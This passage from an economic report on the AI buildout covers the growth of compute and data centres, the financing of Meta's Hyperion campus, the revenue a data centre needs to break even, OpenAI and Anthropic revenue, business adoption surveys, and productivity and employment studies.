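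In Restrepo's model, this means the ceiling on the labour share would fall to a half in a little over six years instead of about five, using the lower estimate of the computing needed to replace a worker. Epoch AI also sees signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in the company's reported sales for the quarter ending in July.

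Computing power can grow much faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the newer chips were more powerful, the computing power it shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Growth in computing capacity may understate how much more companies can do with their chips. AI agents need to move a lot of data between memory and processors, and between chips. When Epoch AI took memory and communication into account, it found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for ordinary computing capacity.

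The largest sites have grown about as fast as the world total. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from the equivalent of about 80,000 H100 chips to 760,000 in May 2026. If the trend continued, the largest site would have the equivalent of about 5 million by January 2028. The largest known site planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, would have 3.7 million, somewhat short of the trend.

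Little of this capacity belongs to the companies that make the best-known models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's disclosed data centre power is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, roughly a ninth of the world's total in January. It concludes that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the most advanced AI. The size of the buildout is therefore a poor measure of how much computing goes into AGI.

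### Power without enough chips

Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. China has plenty of electricity, so it is a useful test of how much electricity alone helps a country build up AI computing power.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei data centre campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They used satellite photographs to count the cooling units on and around the buildings, then estimated how much heat these could remove. Since nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, they could roughly estimate how much computing equipment the buildings could hold. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

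Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined 286 megawatts of power for computers. Three of them seemed to be running, and one photograph showed fan blades blurred by motion. Cottier and Bye estimate that the chips in use are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the range is about 12 percent.

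The campus has as much electrical power as a large American one, so its chips account for most of its shortfall in computing power. If the three working buildings have three quarters of the electrical power, they provide the computing power of about 380 H100s per megawatt. The campus Van Nieuwerburgh describes would provide nearly 1,300 per megawatt, based on Cottier and Bye's estimate that each of Nvidia's recent chips is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

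Huawei can't easily make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. American export controls limit its access to foreign technology, and it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, though, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even with ten times the memory forecast for 2028, Huawei would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

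### Reorganisation or the growth of one industry

Data centres have clearly changed. A rack of ordinary servers used 5 to 10 kilowatts, and fans could keep it cool. AI racks use more than ten times as much and increasingly need liquid coolant piped directly to the chips. Many existing data centres can't house them without extensive rebuilding, much as old factories couldn't easily switch to a separate electric motor for each machine.

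New data centre development is also spreading to regions with available power and willing regulators, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. Companies can train models far from cities because no user is waiting for a reply, whereas a chatbot can answer a little faster from a nearby data centre.

Electricity markets are at an earlier stage. Utilities have changed how they deal with large customers by offering flexible connections, setting minimum bills and requiring customers to bring their own power, and these rules could also apply to steelworks or chemical plants. But utilities are mostly meeting the new demand with familiar kinds of power stations and lines. The IEA's figures don't support the idea that the world is rebuilding its energy supply around AI, since 92 percent of the growth in electricity demand comes from elsewhere.

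The evidence of reorganisation is stronger for chips. Memory makers, chip designers and cloud companies have shifted much of their business towards AI, and computing power has multiplied within a few years. But this change is within one supply chain, and the firms that rent computing power from it may work much as before.

### What limits the pace now

In the United States, the main limit on new data centres appears to be getting power to the site on time. This supports a narrower version of Huang's claim that energy is the binding constraint, since the shortage is mostly of connections and equipment. A large grid connection can take years, much longer than installing computers. Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei's chips are in use about four months after they are sold.

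Demand for chips also still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI. Shortages of chips and power probably matter at different times. Companies arranged power years ago for most data centres opening in 2026, so the supply of chips strongly affects how much computing those centres can offer this year. The power connections that companies can secure now will largely determine how much they can build by 2030. In China, chips are the tighter limit in both periods.

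If the power limit were easing, new projects would connect sooner and the capacity opening each year would keep rising. Shorter waits alone might only mean that developers had cancelled projects and left the queue. Companies would also have less reason to pay for their own generators, and the IEA could raise a projection for 2030 that has barely changed for more than a year. The clearest sign that the chip shortage was easing would be falling rental prices for older chips while data centres stayed busy. If rents fell and data centres were half empty, the shortage would have ended because customers wanted less computing than the data centres' owners had expected.

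## Whether the spending will pay for itself

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that belief in AGI and spending on data centres reinforce each other. AI companies tell investors that AGI is near, investors pay for more computers, and the spending makes AGI look inevitable, which attracts more investors. If so, the hundreds of billions of dollars spent each year may show that companies believe AGI is coming, but they aren't evidence that the companies are right.

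The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a promise that large can justify almost any cost. As a precedent, it cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the American government spent a billion dollars hoping for broad advances in AI and got very little for it.

The spending alone is weak evidence that the investment will pay off. The companies' own expectations are harder to dismiss, because they know how many customers they have and what those customers pay. The data centres could also pay for themselves without AGI, if enough firms bought ordinary AI services.

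The equipment may also lose its value before the profits arrive. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026), an article for property investors, warns of chips losing their value before their leases end. If chips bought with a ten-year loan are nearly worthless after five years, their owner will still owe a lot of money on them.

### Where the money comes from

The five biggest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, spent about $97 billion on capital investments in 2020. Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026. That would for the first time exceed their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in after running costs, so they would have to find the difference elsewhere.

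Some of the money for data centres comes from ordinary borrowing. Meta issued $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, which roughly doubled its debt. But the big companies increasingly rent data centres from owners who borrowed to build them. The lenders include banks and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. When Meta paid for its own data centres, its shareholders would have borne nearly all the loss from an unprofitable one, but it is much harder to say who would bear that loss now.

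### Who owns Hyperion and who owes the money

The financing of Hyperion, Meta's huge data centre in Louisiana, shows how these deals work. Meta had already spent $1.3 billion on the project when the bank Morgan Stanley proposed that someone else do the borrowing, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street*. The investment firm Blue Owl put in about $3 billion for 80 percent of a joint venture called Beignet Investor, and Meta kept the rest.

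Beignet then borrowed $27.3 billion by selling bonds that pay 6.58 percent interest, or about $1.8 billion a year. The asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them (Fortune, 2025). Beignet owns Laidley, the company that will own the finished campus. Meta will rent the campus from June 2029, and Beignet will use the rent to repay the bondholders. The rating agency S&P graded the bonds only one notch below Meta's own debt because the money to repay them comes from Meta, according to highyieldharry's corporate debt newsletter, *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*.

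Meta's lease runs for four years and can be renewed up to four times, for four years each, so it could end in 2033 or last as long as 20 years. To reassure the lenders, Meta gave a residual value guarantee. If it leaves during the first 16 years and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a limit that falls over time.

Who loses if demand for AI disappoints therefore depends on when it happens and what Meta does:

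- If construction runs late, Meta still has to pay rent from June 2029, though it gets credits that it can recover gradually. It also pays for any costs beyond 105 percent of the budget, according to findvalue23, in *Study*, another investment newsletter.
- If the campus opens and Meta keeps renewing, Meta's shareholders bear the loss, because the company is paying for computing that earns too little.
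- If Meta leaves, the loss is shared. Suppose that in 2033 the campus would sell for only $12 billion, the guarantee pays its maximum of, say, $10 billion, and Beignet still owes $25 billion. The owners' stakes would be worthless and the bondholders would be $3 billion short.

许 reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that Beignet has about $27 billion of debt against $30 billion of assets, so a 10 percent fall in the value of the campus would wipe out the owners' stakes. The expected income is only about 1.15 times the debt payments.

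Meta doesn't have to show Beignet's debt on its own balance sheet, because it is only a minority owner. It doesn't have to record rent for later lease terms either, because it hasn't promised to renew. As kendoble (2026) points out in *Writing · AI / Automation / Tech*, accounting rules require Meta to record the guarantee only if a payout is "probable". Each omission is reasonable on its own. But if the campus loses much of its value, Meta will have to either keep paying rent or pay out on the guarantee, and its balance sheet may show neither obligation. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum".

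He estimates that companies have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt through arrangements of this kind, and that banks hold roughly half of it. He thinks it is too early to say that this threatens the financial system, but nobody can currently trace where any losses would end up. The Information reports that AI-related debt is performing well so far, but most of the loans are too new to have run into trouble.

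### What one gigawatt has to earn

Whether these deals work out depends on how much a data centre can earn. Of the $41 billion that a gigawatt costs, about $28 billion goes on computers and networks and $13 billion on buildings and power equipment. To find the revenue needed to break even, treat each part as a loan that the owner repays in equal yearly amounts, as with a mortgage:

yearly payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

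Here r is the cost of capital, meaning the average return that lenders and shareholders require, and n is the number of years the asset lasts. If r is 10 percent, the computers last 5 years and the buildings last 20, then the computers cost $7.4 billion a year and the buildings $1.5 billion. Running costs add $2 billion, of which electricity is about $600 million and the rest is a rough allowance for staff, repairs, insurance and taxes. The gigawatt has to bring in about $10.9 billion a year to cover these costs.

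The answer changes a lot with the life of the computers. These are the yearly revenues needed, in billions of dollars:

| Cost of capital | Computers last 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 13.6 | 9.8 | 8.1 |
| 10 percent | 14.8 | 10.9 | 9.3 |
| 15 percent | 16.3 | 12.4 | 10.8 |

If better chips make the computers worthless after three years instead of five, the owner needs nearly $4 billion more a year. Raising the cost of capital from 10 to 15 percent adds only $1.5 billion a year. Unsold capacity is worse than either, because an owner who can sell only 60 percent of the computing has to charge two thirds more for it.

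Market prices seem consistent with these figures. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*Dylan Patel*, 2026) that computing typically costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, or $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic take in

Anthropic had revenue of nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. Its annual "run rate" at the end of October was $81 billion. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that the company calculates this figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, so one busy month can inflate it. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives a lower figure, about $68 billion, but that is soon out of date for a company growing this fast.

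OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Estimates of its annualized revenue differ widely. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put it near $70 billion, citing people familiar with the company's finances. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion, unchanged for two months, with the quarter running nearly 20 percent below the company's projections. The lower figure fits the quarterly revenue better.

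Together the two companies take in about $131 billion a year at the latest pace. At $10.9 billion a year per gigawatt, that would pay for 12 gigawatts of data centres, with nothing left for salaries or anything else. If the five big spenders put all of the $800 billion they are investing in 2026 into AI campuses, they could build about 20 gigawatts. Those campuses would need another $213 billion of revenue every year. The true figure is lower, since some of the money goes on warehouses and ordinary cloud services. Other companies also earn money from AI, including Meta, which uses it to help choose advertisements.

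The gap gets much larger if companies build everything they have planned. Van Nieuwerburgh's projected 183 gigawatts would need about $2 trillion a year in revenue, or 15 times what OpenAI and Anthropic take in now. Reaching that by the end of 2032 would require revenue to grow about 58 percent a year. Both companies are growing faster than that, but customers for the next trillion dollars of revenue are much harder to find than customers for the first $100 billion.

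Anthropic's ability to pay for its contracts depends on continued growth. By the end of September it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $71 billion of this is due within 12 months, and another $381 billion by the end of 2030. The $381 billion averages $117 billion a year, nearly one and a half times the company's run-rate revenue of $81 billion at the end of October. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the computers.

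Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers have made no comparable commitment. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers were contractually committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic is trying to move them to multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices.

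The company does have large reserves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, enough to cover nearly two years of payments at next year's level. Serving customers is also very profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on the computing behind its services. It spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and new models. It could cut that spending in an emergency, but would risk falling behind its rivals. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

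Some of the industry's revenue is circular. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's cloud, Amazon reports $5 billion of sales even though no outside customer has bought anything. This makes the cloud companies' sales a poor measure of demand for AI. Anthropic's revenue is better evidence, since more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year.

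### Working backwards from the investment

Those who expect the spending to pay off can point out that revenue has grown very quickly and that AI companies still can't get enough computing. The finance researchers Wachter and Wachter (2026) treat the investment itself as evidence. Their National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, asks how productive AI would have to be for the spending to make sense.

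They start with the same five companies, whose capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. They estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027. They then assume that the companies keep investing until the last dollar only just pays for itself. In their model, if the odds of further breakthroughs stay the same, this means that

new capital stock ÷ old capital stock = new productivity ÷ old productivity

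Companies therefore want 2.7 times as much equipment if AI becomes 2.7 times as productive, the increase that Wachter and Wachter infer from a sevenfold rise in investment. Investment rises proportionally more than the stock of equipment because companies normally replace only part of that stock each year. For example, a company that has 100 machines and replaces 20 a year would have to buy 120 to have 200 within a year. That is six times as many as usual, although its stock only doubles.

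The productivity jump alone would add a total of about 5 percentage points to American economic growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. If both happened, AI would be about 20 times as productive as before the boom. Across their scenarios, the extra growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, and AI's share of the economy ranges from 8 to 39 percent.

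Studies that add up the tasks AI can do find far smaller gains. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Wachter and Wachter's method has an advantage because companies are risking money on their judgement and may know about uses of AI that a researcher's list of tasks leaves out.

But the method measures what companies believe, so if they are wrong, the 2.7 figure measures their error. Applied to telecommunications companies in 1999, it would have implied that they were about to become far more productive, but several of them went bankrupt soon afterwards. This is essentially the AI Now Institute's objection, and Wachter and Wachter's equations don't resolve it because they assume that investors are right on average.

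The companies could also be right about their own profits while the economy gains very little. Suppose a search company spends $50 billion on AI to stop a rival taking $60 billion of its existing profits. The investment pays off, but it only protects money the company was already making. Wachter and Wachter's model doesn't include this kind of rivalry, so in that model the spending would be a sign of higher productivity.

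Hope for AGI causes a similar problem, because companies in the model also buy more equipment when they think another breakthrough has become more likely. The same $1.09 trillion could reflect a large improvement that has already happened, or a smaller one and a lot of optimism about the next. The larger growth scenarios also take the likelihood of further breakthroughs from the industry's own forecasts, so they aren't independent evidence for those forecasts.

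Deals like Hyperion weaken the evidence further, because a company that rents a data centre for four years with an option to leave shows less willingness to lose money than a company that builds one of the same size with its own cash.

### Bidding for computers and for money

Dylan Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI computing by 2028. About a third of new computing in 2026 already goes to them. He reasons that they can make more money from it than anyone else. OpenAI used to lose money each time it served GPT-4, but Anthropic's revenue has since reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, against a cost of $10 million to $15 million. If a drug company could earn only $20 million from the same megawatt, Anthropic could offer $25 million for it and still make a large profit.

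This would benefit the owners of data centres, who could charge well above break-even. But other businesses would have to pay more for computing or do without, which would make it harder for the wider economy to reorganise around AI. Those businesses could still buy finished AI services from the two companies, but the two companies are also moving computing from customers to their own research. That research might eventually produce much better AI, though it brings in no revenue in the meantime.

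Patel's highest figure, $50 million, depends on customers having few equally good alternatives. If several companies offered similar models, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running them. Anthropic names lower token prices as a risk in its prospectus.

The companies are competing for money as well as computers. In the same interview, the two Patels discuss whether more than $10 trillion of AI investment by the end of the decade could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt countries with no AI industry. Wachter and Wachter calculate a much smaller effect, a rise of about half a percentage point in the interest rate on the safest debt. For the gigawatt above, that would raise the revenue needed by only about 1 percent. For a government whose debt equals a year of national income, it would eventually cost half a percent of that income every year. A country with growing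 AI companies could pay for this out of higher tax revenue, but a heavily indebted country without them would be poorer. Half a point wouldn't bankrupt many governments, so the bankruptcies the Patels discuss would require a much larger rise in rates.

### A bust in which the technology survives

Investors can lose a lot of money on a technology that works. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) define a bubble as the part of a price that future profits can't justify, and say its size can vary from one part of an industry to another. In May 2026, they thought the largest public companies in AI infrastructure had real profits behind their prices. They were more worried about speculative data centres, private AI developers with very high valuations, and firms that sell AI applications at thin margins.

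A bust could make AI cheaper to use. Suppose the owner of the $41 billion gigawatt goes bankrupt and somebody buys the whole site for $10 billion. If the computers still have five useful years, then under the same assumptions as before, the new owner would need revenue of only about $4.6 billion a year instead of $10.9 billion. Revenue that was too low for the first owner could therefore be profitable for the second. But the lower prices would last only until the chips needed replacing, unless somebody was willing to pay for new ones.

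AI companies' revenue alone wouldn't show whether a bust was financial or a failure of the technology. If token prices fell by 80 percent and customers used three times as many tokens, revenue would fall by 40 percent even though businesses were doing more with AI than ever. In a purely financial bust, chip rents and share prices would collapse, but people would keep using the computers, which might have new owners. If higher interest rates had caused the bust, data centres might stay full while construction of new ones stopped. If the technology had disappointed, use would fall even at very low prices.

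The clearest evidence would come from firms that had already reorganised. An insurer that had rebuilt its claims department around AI would have little reason to go back because its supplier went bankrupt, if another company offered a similar model at a similar price. If insurers began rehiring claims handlers while AI was cheap and widely available, the technology would have failed at that job.

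## How fast firms are adopting AI and what it has done to productivity

Many people and firms use AI, but only a small minority of firms seem to have reorganised around it. Figures for "AI adoption" tend to hide this difference, because some count people, some count workers and some count firms. In 2026 the figures for firms alone ranged from 24 percent to nearly 90 percent.

### People, workers and firms

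About 62 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in May 2026, up from 45 percent in August 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). That includes people who only ask a chatbot for recipes. Nearly 90 percent of users turn to it every week but only a quarter every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

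Fewer people use generative AI for work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, tracks the share of employed adults who say they use it for their job. That share was 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 35 percent a year earlier. The quarterly increase slowed from 3.4 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025 to 1.8 in the latest quarter. The share includes people who use AI only occasionally. In November 2025, 41 percent used it for work, but only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week.

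The best source on AI adoption by firms is a US Census Bureau survey that covers 1.2 million businesses in rotation. It asks whether the business has used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions". The share answering yes rose from 17 percent in November 2025 to 24 percent by October 2026, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). Before November 2025 the bureau asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent two years later. That question, which the bureau has since dropped, was closer to what economists mean by using AI in production.

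After an executive order, the survey's wording changed again. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The answers may therefore not change much, but if they do, it will be hard to tell whether firms are using AI differently or just responding to the new wording.

No agency counts firms that have changed how they work, so the closest evidence comes from extra questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI, and that 57 percent of those used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. The other 43 percent make up about 8 percent of all firms. The number of functions is only a rough guide to reorganisation, because a firm could give a chatbot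 to five departments and change nothing else, while an insurer that had rebuilt its whole claims department would count as using AI in one function.

### Why the surveys disagree

Executives report much more AI use than the Census Bureau finds. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69 percent said their firms used AI. In the American part of the survey, firms that used AI employed 78 percent of the workforce.

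Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, tries to reconcile that 78 percent with the Census Bureau's 18 percent from about the same time. He thinks the biggest cause of the gap is that the first figure counts workers and the second counts firms. Suppose a town has ten firms. One employs 910 people and uses AI, while the other nine employ ten people each and don't. Only 10 percent of the firms use AI, but 91 percent of the workers have an employer that does. Similarly, American firms with at least 250 employees are less than 1 percent of all firms but provide 56 percent of jobs. By October 2026, about 41 percent of these large firms used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50 employees.

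Weighting by employment accounts for only 14 of the 60 points in the gap. It raises the Census Bureau's own figure from 18 percent to 32 percent. Allen suggests other causes. Executives may know about uses that other respondents miss, and about a tenth of those answering the Census Bureau say they don't know. Executives may also count trivial uses, or feel that they ought to be using AI.

Payment records avoid some of these problems. In September 2026, 55.9 percent of the business customers of Ramp, a company that handles other firms' spending, paid for an AI product, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). But Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American firms. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) also notes that payments miss free tools and AI features built into other software. The highest adoption figure, nearly nine in ten, comes from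 a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. More than a third of its respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) looked at businesses that connect their own software directly to Anthropic's Claude models. In 77 percent of these uses, the business handed Claude a task to complete instead of working through it together, compared with about half of conversations in the ordinary chatbot. This figure counts uses, so it can't show how many firms have reorganised. A shop that uses Claude to sort every incoming email could add thousands of automated tasks without changing anybody's job. The report also suggests that bigger changes are slow because Claude needs the right background information for complex work, and some firms would have to spend a lot on modernising their data to supply it.

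### AI compared with computers, the internet and electricity

Esposito and Zhang compare the spread of four technologies, counting from each one's "first usable product". They use the Niagara transmission line of 1896 for electricity, the first mass-market machines of 1977 for computers, the commercial opening of 1995 for the internet, and the 2019 language model GPT-2 for generative AI.

Counted this way, AI has spread much faster than computers and about as fast as the internet. Seven years after GPT-2, 45 percent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs. Computers reached 25 percent after seven years and 46 percent after 16 years. The internet reached 42 percent after six years. Electric motors supplied about a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara line opened.

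The result depends heavily on when the clock starts. Esposito and Zhang also date each technology's scientific breakthrough and the product that made it a mass standard. For AI the breakthrough is AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and the mass standard is ChatGPT. Here is how long computers and AI took to reach about 45 percent of workers from each date:

| Clock starts at | Computers | Generative AI | AI's speed compared with computers |
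|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (1971 and 2012) | 22 years | 13.5 years | 1.6 times |
| First usable product (1977 and 2019) | 16 years | 7 years | 2.3 times |
| Mass standard (1981 and 2022) | 12 years | 3.5 years | 3.4 times |

Starting the count at GPT-2 makes AI adoption look slower than it probably was. In 1977 people could buy an Apple II and do their accounts on it, whereas hardly anyone outside research used GPT-2. Counting from ChatGPT, AI spread nearly twice as fast as the internet. The measured speed of electrification also depends on the start date. Electric motors passed half of factory power around 1919, 37 years after the first commercial sale of power in 1882 but only 23 years after Niagara.

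The comparison also ignores how much time people spend using each technology. An office worker with a computer in 1984 probably used it for hours a day, whereas the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### Large gains on single tasks

The clearest evidence is about single tasks, though much of it is now dated. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents in 2020 and 2021 as they got access, at different times, to an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant helped them solve 15 percent more problems per hour. Inexperienced agents gained the most, and the best agents gained very little. In a 2023 experiment, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. That group took about 40 percent less time, and evaluators rated their work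 more highly.

*AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), finds that AI typically raises productivity by 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so the results may not carry over to messier work. On the other hand, the experiments used AI far weaker than current models.

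A large gain on one task can be a very small gain for the economy. Suppose the 45 percent of workers who use AI do so for two hours of a 40-hour week, and get 25 percent more done in those hours:

0.45 × 0.05 × 0.25 ≈ 0.006

By one estimate, AI has raised output per hour by about 0.6 percent in total, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. The estimate leaves out work that AI agents do unattended, which could add much more at firms that use them heavily.

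### Pay and hiring in Denmark

Denmark is one of the best places to study AI's effects on jobs because researchers there can match surveys about AI to official records of pay and employment. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots should affect the most, such as software development, accounting and teaching.

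They compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and for similar workers who didn't use chatbots. If users' pay rose by 6 percent and the others' by 5 percent, for example, the estimated effect would be about 1 percent. The actual estimates were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day.

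Workers' jobs had changed more than their pay. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and provided both the tools and training, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Where employers actively promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use.

Most users (85 percent) put the time they saved into other tasks, which helps explain why the records showed no effect on pay or hours. An accountant who saves an hour and spends it checking more invoices works the same hours for the same pay, even though the firm gets more done. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't test whether firms got more done, because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022. Their results are therefore good evidence about pay and hours but provide little evidence about productivity.

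A newer Danish study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), finds a much larger effect. The researchers took firms that first reported using AI in 2023, estimated each firm's growth trend from 2021 and 2022, and measured how far it later departed from that trend. By late 2025, the firms' employment had fallen about 11 percent below trend compared with similar firms that didn't use AI.

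The whole gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, where employment ended up about 15 percent below trend. For example, a firm with 40 employees that had been growing by 5 percent a year would have 46 after three years on trend, but 39 at 15 percent below it. It could reach 39 without dismissing anyone, by not replacing one person who left. The firms in the study did mostly hire less, especially in occupations exposed to AI, and wages didn't change.

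Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all this, since a firm might adopt AI because it has already decided to hire less. The trends also come from two unusual years, when many firms were recovering from the pandemic. Firms with and without AI both stayed close to trend before 2023, but this is partly to be expected because the trends were drawn from those years.

Bonin and colleagues' longer period explains only part of the difference between the two studies, because they already find a gap of about 6 percent after two years, around when Humlum and Vestergaard's data end. Humlum and Vestergaard looked at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, whereas Bonin and colleagues cover any use of AI. An effect limited to small firms could also disappear in an average that includes large ones.

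Neither study finds a national shortage of jobs. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, said that "the transformation we expected from AI has begun", but that the people these firms would once have hired seem to have found work elsewhere (Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026)).

### Young workers and headcount

The most worrying US evidence concerns people starting their careers. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots, so something else may have caused much of it.

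The junior share of a firm's staff can fall without any loss of junior jobs. If a firm with ten junior and ten senior employees hires five more senior people, the junior share drops from 50 to 40 percent. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) found roughly this pattern in 154 million employment records from 41 countries. At companies that adopted AI, the junior share fell mainly because senior employment grew. The paper inferred adoption from job advertisements that mentioned using generative AI, so it probably missed firms that use it without mentioning it in job advertisements.

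Most firms say AI has not changed their headcount. In a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent of businesses said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0 percent said it had decreased it, and the rest reported no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when only about 5 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services. But firms may not count people they would have hired if not for AI, which matters if the Danish pattern holds elsewhere.

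Esposito and Zhang compared official payroll data for 72 American industries through early 2026 and found no significant difference in job losses between industries more and less exposed to language models. In their model, a sudden improvement in AI would have cut paid hours by 4.6 percent, which the data rule out. If the same improvement were spread over seven years, paid hours would never fall by more than about 0.2 percent, which is too little to distinguish from no effect in the payroll data so far.

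### Whether national productivity has taken off

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI's effect on productivity had become visible. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that he estimated American productivity growth at about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the past decade's average of 1.4 percent. Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve theory, thinks the economy is moving from its investment phase to a "harvest phase".

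His argument drew on new government figures, which cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If fewer people produced the same amount, each must have produced more. But the revision removed 403,000 jobs, only about a quarter of 1 percent of American employment, so it adds roughly a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth. Most of the jump comes from strong output growth in a year when firms hired very few people.

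AI is only one possible reason for that. Some technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and have been cutting jobs since. New data centres also raise output per worker without necessarily raising total factor productivity. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation figures, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms. Brynjolfsson himself said it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend.

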